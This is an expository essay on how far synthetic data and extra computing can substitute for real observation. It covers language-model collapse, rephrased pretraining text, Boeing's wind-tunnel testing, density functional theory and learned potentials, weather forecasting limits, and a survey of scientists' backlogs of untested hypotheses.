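Developers rarely throw away their old data, so in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared adding synthetic data to the old data in each generation with replacing the old data. They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

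The normal distribution shows why. Suppose the variance σ² is known and each generation only has to estimate the mean, from sets of *T* numbers. The first estimate has an error variance of σ²/*T*. If every generation uses only the newest set, each adds an independent error of the same size, and after *n* generations the error variance is *n* times as large. If every generation uses all the sets so far, the newest is only 1/*n* of the data and moves the estimate by 1/*n* of its own random error. The error variance is then

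$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\Big)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

After 100 generations, replacing the data each time multiplies the error variance by 100, while adding to the data multiplies it by 1.63. With more generations, the second factor approaches π²/6, about 1.64, which gave *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. Using only the real numbers would keep the factor at 1. In this example, the synthetic numbers only increase the error, and keeping the real ones limits the increase.

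The amount of data alone does not explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried fully synthetic collections that grew as fast as the combined ones, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Their evidence is limited because the "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and so were much more uniform than web text. For a model that generates pictures of faces, keeping the real data slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

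Later theory narrowed the claim. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding to the data prevents collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but also that some models collapse severely anyway. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but the two papers define collapse differently. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model collapses if its error keeps growing over the generations. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with an equally large set of real data, so each synthetic example takes the place of a real one. A developer who has already used all the available text does not have that option, and would compare synthetic text with training on the same text again.

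### What unlimited computing gets from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low a language model's loss could go with unlimited computing and a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web text, roughly 164,000 documents.

The obvious way to use more computing on a fixed text is to train on it repeatedly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a 2023 formula in which the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially. Kim and colleagues found that the value can become negative. After too many passes, the network memorises its text and gets worse at predicting other text, and making the network larger eventually has the same effect.

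The remedy was a much stronger *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. With up to 30 times the usual amount, the loss fell steadily with the number of weights *N*, in billions:

$$L=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

Doubling the network's size halves the first term, but no network of this kind gets below 3.43. An *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, does better.

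| Recipe | Best loss | Real text that the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: repetition and larger networks | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited network size | 3.43 | About 460 million |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size and number of networks | 3.17 | About 1 billion |

These losses use natural logarithms, so a loss of 3.75 corresponds to choosing among 43 equally likely tokens and 3.17 to choosing among 24. With unlimited text as well, Kim and colleagues' curves level off near 1.9, or about 7 tokens. Unlimited computing on the 200 million tokens closes only about a third of the gap between 3.75 and 1.9. The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble they trained, with five networks, had the same effect as 3.75 times as much text, compared with the extrapolated 5.17 times.

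The advantage seems to be a constant factor. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found at least a fivefold gain at every size. If the pattern holds, unlimited computing would give a developer a one-time gain equivalent to having about five times as much text.

Training on sampled text also helped, although sampling adds no information. A network with 300 million weights generated text without a prompt, and a fresh network of the same design trained on a mixture of this and the real text. The fresh network's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single network trained on real text alone. This is probably because networks with different random starts learn different patterns from the same text, and the fresh network ends up with some of both. An ensemble of such fresh networks levels off at a loss of 3.32, almost the same as an ordinary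 ensemble's 3.31, so sampling appears to be a way of combining an ensemble into one network.

### Exchange rates for rephrased text

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times. This was as useful as having 1.48 times as much real text, though the benefit had almost stopped growing by the 32nd version. Rephrasing also lowered the limit for ensembles by at least 0.12, an improvement that ensembling alone cannot provide.

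Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Splitting the document into pieces and inserting generated reasoning that leads from each piece to the next raised it to 1.80. With these long documents, the network could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting, which explains most of their growing advantage.

The largest study of mixtures is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from outlines, without a document to rewrite,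 was clearly worse. Kang and colleagues see signs of collapse after a single generation with the textbooks, but not with rephrased text.

The web text in this comparison was an unfiltered crawl, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up the text, which an ordinary quality filter could also do. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared over a trillion generated tokens with a stricter baseline, DCLM, a leading collection of filtered web text. A mix of half rephrased and half real text still did better, with an average benchmark score of up to 17.2 against 13.8 for DCLM.

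They too found that mixtures of real and rephrased text beat rephrased text alone in all four formats they tested. With tutorials, for example, the mixture scored 14.3 and rephrased text alone scored 12.3. Real text seems to supply variety that is lost in rewriting. When turning documents into maths problems, Qwen 3 followed instructions perfectly, while SmolLM2, a rewriter of the same size, gave a complete solution only 68 per cent of the time. Yet SmolLM2's text was better for training. Qwen 3 started 115 of 1,000 outputs with the same words, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

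The best share of rephrased text in the training data depends on the test. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary prose and found that about 30 per cent was best. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of them sets of questions, and found that 60 to 80 per cent was best. Their rewriter often produced questions and answers, so part of the difference probably comes from training on text in the same format as the test.

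It also depends on the budget. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charge the cost of rewriting to the training run. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, of which a rewriter with $N_r$ weights produces a share *R*, the total number of arithmetic operations is about

$$C=6ND+4N_rRD$$

Rewriting 32 per cent of the text adds 21 per cent to the computation if the rewriter is as large as the model, and 2 per cent if the model is ten times larger than the rewriter. The best share of general web text to rewrite therefore rose from under 10 per cent in the smallest runs to 32 per cent at 10²² operations.

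### The rewriter's own knowledge

The extra computing, and not just the rewriter's knowledge, seems to contribute to the gain. The rewriter could pass on a lot of knowledge, since Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the stock that Llama rewrote for Kim and colleagues. But if the student were mainly absorbing this knowledge, better-informed rewriters should help more, and mostly they do not. In Niklaus and colleagues' main comparison, a rewriter with 1 billion weights gave slightly better results than one with 27 billion, and Kang and colleagues found no benefit from 70 billion over 8 billion.

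Roberts and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They trained a rewriter only on a set of 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite them, and trained a new model of the same size on the original and rewritten text together. At every size up to 3 billion weights, the new model beat the best model trained on repeated passes through the original text alone. The researchers still chose the formats for the rewrites, such as tables and tutorials, but no outside text came in through a stronger model. This is the best evidence that repeated training on a corpus leaves usable structure unlearned and that computing can extract it.

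Rewriting can add information when the rewriting model has learned things that the original corpus covers poorly. In their other experiments, Roberts and colleagues used SmolLM2, which had trained on special collections of mathematics and code, to rewrite educational web pages. For predicting mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text in the training data rose to 100 per cent. At the largest budget, the model trained with these rewrites beat SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, using a tenth of the training computation. On programming languages it needed 0.69 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 1.11 without rewrites and 0.51 for SmolLM2. It did better than SmolLM2 on ordinary prose, which its own corpus covered well, but worse on code, where it depended on SmolLM2's rewrites.

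The highest exchange rates come from Yu and Xiong, who report that their rephrased text was worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much unique text as repetition was. In one case, a model trained on 2.2 billion tokens of real text and rephrasings of it slightly outscored a model trained on 57 billion different tokens, by 55.8 to 55.6 per cent. It did better on common-sense questions but worse at choosing how an everyday passage continues, where it scored 49 per cent against 53. The model that did the rephrasing had been trained on far more text than the student, and one of its rewards favoured material that resembled a set of instruction tasks, so some of the gain probably comes from distillation and practice at answering questions.

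### Facts that the corpus does not record

Average loss and benchmark scores can improve without a model learning any new facts. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias, can examine facts separately because the researchers know which documents their models learned from. They turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles, with some cookery pages and other small additions, into a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. They asked their largest model about various subjects and checked each claim in its answers against Wikipedia.

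| | Declined to answer: subjects in the corpus | Declined to answer: other subjects | Correct share of checkable claims: subjects in the corpus | Correct share of checkable claims: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the synthetic corpus | 20% | 67% | 82% | 62% |
| Web-trained model of similar active size | – | 7% | 83% | 81% |

The synthetic-text model was about as accurate as the web-trained one on subjects from its own articles, although the web-trained model was trained on 100 times as many tokens. On other subjects it mostly declined to answer, and when it did answer it was wrong much more often. It had learned to decline from its practice questions, a fifth of which called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Its correct claims about those other subjects may come from passing mentions in the articles, safe guesses, or the models that wrote the corpus. The paper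 says the articles set a "hard ceiling" on what the model can know.

Adding new documents raised that ceiling. The same team further trained a smaller model on text generated from Wikipedia articles on telecommunications and about 90 million tokens of technical standards. The model's accuracy on a set of telecommunications questions rose from 42 to 57 per cent. In a separate test, another AI model rated its answers at 68 out of 100, compared with 59 for a version that had only the Wikipedia articles and 28 for the original model. The standards contained details that rewriting the Wikipedia articles would not have produced.

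Computing can still yield statements that nobody wrote down. If one document gives the year a bridge opened and another gives the year it closed, a rewriter with access to both can calculate how long it was in use, and a model can learn the answer. If the corpus ends before the bridge closes, a model can estimate its remaining life from the histories of similar bridges. But if a flood destroys the bridge the following spring, a model can't learn the date from those histories, even with a thousand more versions of them.

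## The record in engineering and science

Engineers and scientists were replacing measurements with simulations decades before robots were trained in them. Wing designers, chemists and weather forecasters know the equations that govern their subjects, but they still depend on observation. Wing designers don't have enough computing power to calculate the smallest swirls of air. Chemists cannot solve their equation exactly for more than a few electrons, and forecasters cannot measure the present state of the atmosphere well enough.

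### From 77 wings to 11

According to Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the aircraft of 1980, then 38, 18 and 11 for later ones and 11 again for the 787. Over the same period, the number of airflow simulations rose to 60 times its starting level. Boeing had predicted in a 2003 news release that the 787 would need "no more than a dozen" wings.

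The simulations use *computational fluid dynamics* (CFD), which divides the space around an aircraft into cells and calculates how air moves between them. A designer can change the twist of a simulated wing and rerun the program, but testing the same change in a wind tunnel means making another wing. Boeing needed nearly four months to build one tunnel model of the 787, with many parts accurate to 0.15 millimetres. Engineers therefore came to compare shapes on the computer and build models of only the most promising.

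In a few cases, engineers skipped the wind tunnel. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, describe the small fins that Boeing put on the nose of the 737 in 2004 to make the cockpit quieter. Boeing designed them by simulation, ran no aerodynamic tests, and measured the noise in flight.

The number of wings tested fell by 86 per cent, but *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) puts the reduction in tunnel testing for the aircraft's outer shape at only 50 per cent, presumably because each remaining wing got more tests. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, who both worked at Boeing, estimate that a new wing with its flaps and controls still occupies a tunnel day and night for about a year. Simulation is cheaper for the first few conditions, but once the wind-tunnel model is built, a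 tunnel can test hundreds of combinations of speed and angle at little extra cost.

### Where the air leaves the wing

In cruise, air follows the surface of the wing and only a thin layer next to it is turbulent, so simplified equations work well. For landing, the pilot extends slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, and flies at a steeper angle to the oncoming air. The air may then break away from the surface, which engineers call *separation*. If too much of it breaks away, the wing stalls and loses lift. An aircraft's certification depends on how it behaves in these conditions, and testing them takes up most of the remaining wind-tunnel time.

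In NASA's CFD Vision 2030 study (2014), Jeffrey Slotnick and colleagues concluded that reliable use of CFD had stayed confined to a small but important part of the flight range, because the methods could not reliably predict turbulent, separated flow. This explains why the count of wings stopped falling better than a shortage of simulations would, since Boeing was running more of them than ever. (The count was also too low by then to fall much further.)

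The equations for the motion of air date from the 19th century, so the difficulty is how to use them. Turbulent air contains eddies down to a fraction of a millimetre, far too small for the cells of an affordable simulation. Most programs therefore calculate only average speeds. But the equations contain products of speeds, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

$$\overline{uv}=\bar u\,\bar v+\overline{u'v'}$$

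Here *u* and *v* are speeds in two directions, a bar marks an average and a dash marks the departure from it. Suppose a gusty wind blows at 90 metres per second half the time and 110 the other half. The square of its average speed is 10,000, but the average of its squared speed is 10,100. The calculation has to include the extra 100, which can't be derived from the average speed. Engineers estimate it with a *turbulence model*, a formula with constants fitted to experiments. These formulas work where air follows a surface but often fail where it has separated from the surface.

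Calculating every eddy would remove the need for a formula. The computing required grows roughly with the cube of the *Reynolds number*, which is speed times size divided by the air's viscosity. In one of Tinoco's comparisons, the Reynolds number is 3 million for an ordinary tunnel test and 40 million for conditions closer to flight, so simulating the latter would take about 2,400 times as much computing. By 2010 researchers had simulated a golf ball this way, on a grid of about a billion points, but they still could not simulate a tennis ball because of its fuzz. Philippe Spalart had forecast in 2000 that such calculations would reach whole aircraft around 2080. By 2016 he doubted that it would happen this century, because the forecast assumed that computing power would keep doubling every two years. At that rate, computing power would have to increase about 4 billion times between 2016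 and 2080.

Engineers thus solve problems of separated flow by observation, largely because they lack the computing power to simulate it. In a wind tunnel, real air follows the equations faster than any computer can solve them. But Spalart and Venkatakrishnan also state that unlimited computing power would not be enough to solve computational fluid dynamics. A simulation also needs the exact shape of the wing, which bends under load, and the roughness of its surface, which partly determines where the flow turns from smooth to turbulent.

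A wind tunnel is an imperfect simulator too. The model is small, and the walls and mounting disturb the air, so engineers correct the readings, sometimes using CFD. Tinoco describes a team at Boeing that struggled for nearly a year to match a tunnel measurement of where a shock wave sat on a wing. The shock's position turned out to be so sensitive to speed and angle that repeated tunnel tests gave different results.

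### Larger eddies, better predictions

A compromise is to calculate the large eddies directly and use a formula only for the small ones and for the air closest to the surface. This still takes a lot of computing. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan estimate that a wing in flight would need about 100 billion grid points, and roughly three times as many with its flaps out.

Since 2010, research groups have tested both approaches on landing configurations in public workshops. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews the first five. In the third, only 32 per cent of the programs passed a check that they solved a standard turbulence model correctly. Nearly all passed in the fourth, yet their predictions near stall still varied widely, so programming mistakes were not the main problem. Averaged simulations showed wedges of separated air across almost the full width of the outer wing from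 front to back, but oil on the tunnel model had traced small triangles. When such a simulation did give the right lift near stall, its errors had happened to cancel. Simulations that resolved the large eddies predicted the pattern of separation correctly.

NASA set its researchers the goal of predicting an aircraft's maximum lift to within 5 per cent. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of experts who agreed that there had been significant progress. However, the new methods were often worse than the old ones at shallow angles, and nobody had shown a true prediction for a landing configuration that researchers had not already used to check their programs. Ball had asked in 2008 when simulation would replace demonstration in aircraft certification, and some of the experts at the meeting still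 thought that was very far away.

In easier conditions, simulators can predict a result before the test. In 2006, participants in another workshop calculated how much a small fairing where the wing meets the body would reduce drag. Their answers disagreed until Tinoco set aside those with an implausibly large bubble of separated air. NASA's test of the shape in October 2007 confirmed the remaining predictions.

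Engineers can now also train a network on finished simulations to estimate the airflow around a new shape without running another simulation. Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *HiLiftAeroML*, used 1,800 simulations covering 180 slat and flap settings at ten angles of attack each. They scored the predicted lift on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The better of two networks scored 0.99 on held-out cases similar to its training data, and also on larger flap and slat deflections than it had trained on. On angles of attack outside its training range, it scored −2.9, much worse than guessing the average, and its error in surface pressure rose from 5 to 49 per cent. The network can replace repeated simulations of similar cases, but it fails where the airflow behaves differently, which is also where engineers most want to avoid tunnel tests.

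### One equation and too many electrons

The behaviour of electrons in a material follows from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known for a century. The computational physicist titotal, who wrote about the falling apple, used his own field to show how little knowing the equation can help. His example is again the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell absorbs. He asked how long a computer would take to calculate the band gap of any given crystal to within 1 per cent.

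The equation does not treat electrons separately, because each one repels all the others. An exact description has to assign a number to every possible arrangement of all of them. With *K* grid points in each of three directions and *N* electrons, that comes to

$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One sodium and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points in each direction they require 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

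Physicists therefore use approximations. *Density functional theory* (DFT) replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only *K*³ numbers. In principle nothing is lost, but one term in the energy, the *exchange-correlation functional*, has no known practical formula that is exact. The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread out evenly. A more accurate method, GW, calculates their effect on one another in more detail. titotal estimated the times on a machine with 128 processor cores, assuming that both methods would take equally long for a single electron:

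| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gives less than half the true band gap. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, the most careful version of GW was off by 8 per cent for diamond, 7 per cent for calcium oxide and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. His question was therefore a trick, since no practical method could guarantee accuracy to within 1 per cent, however much computing it used. Running LDA for longer makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error, just as running more trials doesn't correct a faulty simulator.

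The calculations are still useful for screening. If a rough method eliminates 90 per cent of 10,000 candidate materials, and a better one eliminates 90 per cent of the rest, a laboratory has only 100 left to make. As with Boeing's wings, the simulation has to be accurate enough to reject poor candidates, and a final measurement reveals its errors.

### Objections from AlphaFold and chess

Readers replied to titotal that the limits of current methods are weak evidence of what a much better physicist could do. One pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The equations underlying protein folding are just as unmanageable, and earlier approximations were also poor, but AlphaFold's neural network easily outperformed them.

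titotal replied that one hard problem may turn out to be easier than expected without the next one doing so. Another reader added that physicists can often model proteins without quantum mechanics, while band gaps depend on it. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, and from related sequences found in living things. It did not work out the shapes from the laws of physics, so its success is evidence for the value of observation as much as for clever approximation.

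Another objection was that a problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases people care about. Someone who wanted only the band gap of diamond might find a special method for it. One reader doubted that physicists would still be using the GW approximation in a hundred years. Another reader said they would expect to lose to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen even though Carlsen does not play perfectly.

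These readers are right that the errors of 2006 do not mark a mathematical limit. titotal acknowledged that quantum computers or better approximations might do much better, and the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 showed that experts can misjudge how much searching a problem requires. But his narrower point holds, because knowing the equation does not guarantee that we can compute the answer in practice, and nobody has shown how far the approximations can improve.

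### Accuracy inherited from the teacher

Since then, chemists have used a great deal of computing to produce training data for *learned potentials*. These are networks that take the positions of atoms and predict their energy and the forces on them, using a small fraction of the computing that DFT needs. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of molecules. It includes more than 140 million DFT calculations on molecules and clusters of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, an average of about 47 each, mostly on Meta's servers when they would otherwise have been idle.

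Levine and colleagues chose one of the most accurate functionals their computing budget allowed, because every network trained on the data will also learn the functional's errors. Their tests score networks by how closely they match DFT, so a network with a perfect score would be only as accurate as the functional, whose results may still differ from experiment.

For crystals, the functional is often the larger source of error. Most potentials for crystals are trained on calculations that use a functional called PBE. According to *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026), PBE's error in the energy released when a crystal forms is 50 to 200 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, while recent networks differ from PBE by only tens of meV. If PBE is typically off by 100 meV, a network differs from PBE by 30 meV, and the two errors are independent, the total error is √(100² + 30²), or about 104 meV. Adding enough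 PBE calculations to eliminate the network's error would reduce the total only to 100 meV.

An error of this size can change a qualitative conclusion. Hafnium dioxide, an insulator in computer chips, can form several crystal structures with similar energies. *A wrong ground-state structure of HfO2 predicted by machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks trained on PBE data predicted the wrong structure to be the most stable. The researchers compared PBE with other functionals and found that the mistake came from PBE. A larger network or more PBE data would have reproduced the mistake more closely.

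More computing can make DFT more accurate if it is used to produce better training data. Methods that work with the full description of the electrons are much more accurate than ordinary DFT, but they take so much computing that people mostly use them on small molecules. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) describes Skala, a functional learned from such calculations. It beats leading functionals of a type that takes more computing on a wide range of molecules without transition metals, and it became more accurate as the researchers added data, without taking more computing to use. That gain required no new laboratory measurements, because the added calculations worked out more of what the Schrödinger equation already implies.

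A network might even become more accurate than the methods used to train it. Suppose three methods, each more accurate than the last, give an energy of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.70. If each further step is half the size of the one before, the values converge on 0.60, which none of the three methods gave. *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are* (2026) describes networks trained across a continuous range of functionals, and credits two members of the team with showing in preliminary work that a potential can be more accurate than the methods that trained it. This depends on the errors following a pattern, and the errors of functionals do not always follow one.

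Experiments remain the way to find out how wrong a calculation is. *Errors that matter* (2026) combines many functionals and uses measurements to calibrate their spread, so that the spread indicates the likely error against experiment. If all the functionals shared a fault, their agreement would be misleading, and more calculations with them would not reveal it.

### The weather now

Weather forecasters have good equations and enough computing power to solve them approximately for the whole planet several times a day, but they do not know the exact starting state of the atmosphere. The main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has about 900 million grid points, with several quantities at each, such as temperature and wind. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations supply tens of millions of observations a day, but leave much of the atmosphere unmeasured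 at any given moment.

Forecasters fill the gaps with the simulator itself. They take the last forecast for the present hour and correct it with the new observations. For a single temperature, the best correction is

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_f+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(y-x_f)$$

where $x_f$ is the forecast, *y* the observation, and the two σ values are their typical errors. If the forecast is 10 °C and a thermometer reads 12 °C, each with a typical error of 1 degree, the estimate is 11 °C with an error of about 0.7. The forecast carries information from earlier observations, often made far away, since a storm that a ship reported yesterday has moved somewhere else today. Computing therefore makes each observation go further, but it cannot recover a disturbance that no instrument picked up.

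Small errors in this estimate grow. If the error starts at $e_0$ and doubles every τ days, then after *t* days it is

$$e(t)=e_0\,2^{t/\tau}$$

Suppose the error in a weather forecast starts at 1 per cent of the normal difference between one day's weather and another's, and doubles every day and a half. It reaches 100 per cent after ten days, when the forecast is no better than picking a past day at random from the same season. Starting data ten times as accurate would postpone this to day 15. A faster computer would not postpone it at all if the model were already perfect.

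Real errors do not grow this regularly, but the example comes close to the best-known estimate. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues ran two leading global models from slightly different starting states. They found that cutting the present uncertainty in the starting state to a tenth would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics by up to five days. They found much less room to improve forecasts of thunderstorms.

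The formula would allow a forecast of any length, given good enough instruments. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered this sensitivity, argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere does not, because errors in small features grow faster. An error in a single cloud can double within an hour or so and then spread to larger features. In a simplified version of his argument, suppose that errors in features half the size of a large storm take five days to spoil the forecast of the storm. Each further halving adds only 0.63 times as many days as the one before:

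$$5+3.1+2.0+1.3+\dots\approx 13.5$$

The range of weather forecasts never exceeds two weeks, however fine the measurements become. Better instruments help below that limit, where forecasting is held back partly by a lack of information, but no practical improvement in observation or computing would extend forecasts beyond it.

### Learned forecasts and the two-week limit

Since 2022, networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten the physics programs. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues reported that it beat ECMWF's best single forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model alongside its physics model.

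Records of past weather improved forecasts even though the equations were already known. Physics programs cannot resolve individual clouds, so forecasters use fitted formulas for whatever is smaller than a grid cell, as wing designers do. A network can learn from the records what those formulas get wrong. But GraphCast still depends on physics programs. One combined the old observations into the record it trained on, and one prepares the starting state for each new forecast. In 2025 Anna Allen and colleagues presented Aardvark Weather, a network that produces forecasts directly from observations. This removes the physics program from daily use, but it does not increase the number of instruments supplying the observations.

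In the same year Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to question the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting state of each forecast for 2020 until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the later weather. GraphCast's starting state also contains hundreds of millions of numbers, so adjusting them could compensate for the network's own faults. Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving the adjusted states to a different network, Pangu-Weather. Its errors fell most on day four, by 21 per cent. Some of the adjustments therefore seem to have corrected real errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere, but much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

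GraphCast is also an unreliable test of Lorenz's limit on weather prediction if it behaves like Pangu-Weather. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, and so would wrongly suggest that the atmosphere can be predicted indefinitely. For starting errors as large as today's, its results roughly agreed with those of physics-based models. Such a network learns from a record too coarse to contain individual clouds, so it has little chance to learn how errors at that scale spread. Lorenz's limit could still be wrong, but showing that would take a model that represents individual clouds, or forecasts issued in advance.

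### What scientists report about their backlogs

Simulation reduced the number of wings Boeing had to test by ruling out poor designs. AI can have the opposite effect if it produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

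The gap between 41 and 25 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points in a random sample of this size. The answers are harder to interpret. Suppose the scientists in a laboratory think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so their list of untested hypotheses grows by two. If AI makes both activities 50 per cent faster, they think of 15 and test 12, and the list grows by three. They would truthfully report a longer list, even though testing has sped up just as much as thinking. The list may also be longer because AI suggests more ideas that are not worth testing.

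People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use the tools. Tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason not to treat seven hours a week as a measurement. Scientists can probably judge a backlog more easily than time saved, since many have a list of experiments they would like to run.

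The survey is therefore fair evidence that many scientists feel they lack tests more than ideas. It had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the change. It also cannot show whether discoveries have slowed down or sped up. Laboratory records of how many experiments began and finished each month, before and after the scientists started using AI, would be better evidence. They would also show whether experiments chosen with the help of AI succeed more often, as Boeing's last 11 wings presumably did compared with the first 77.
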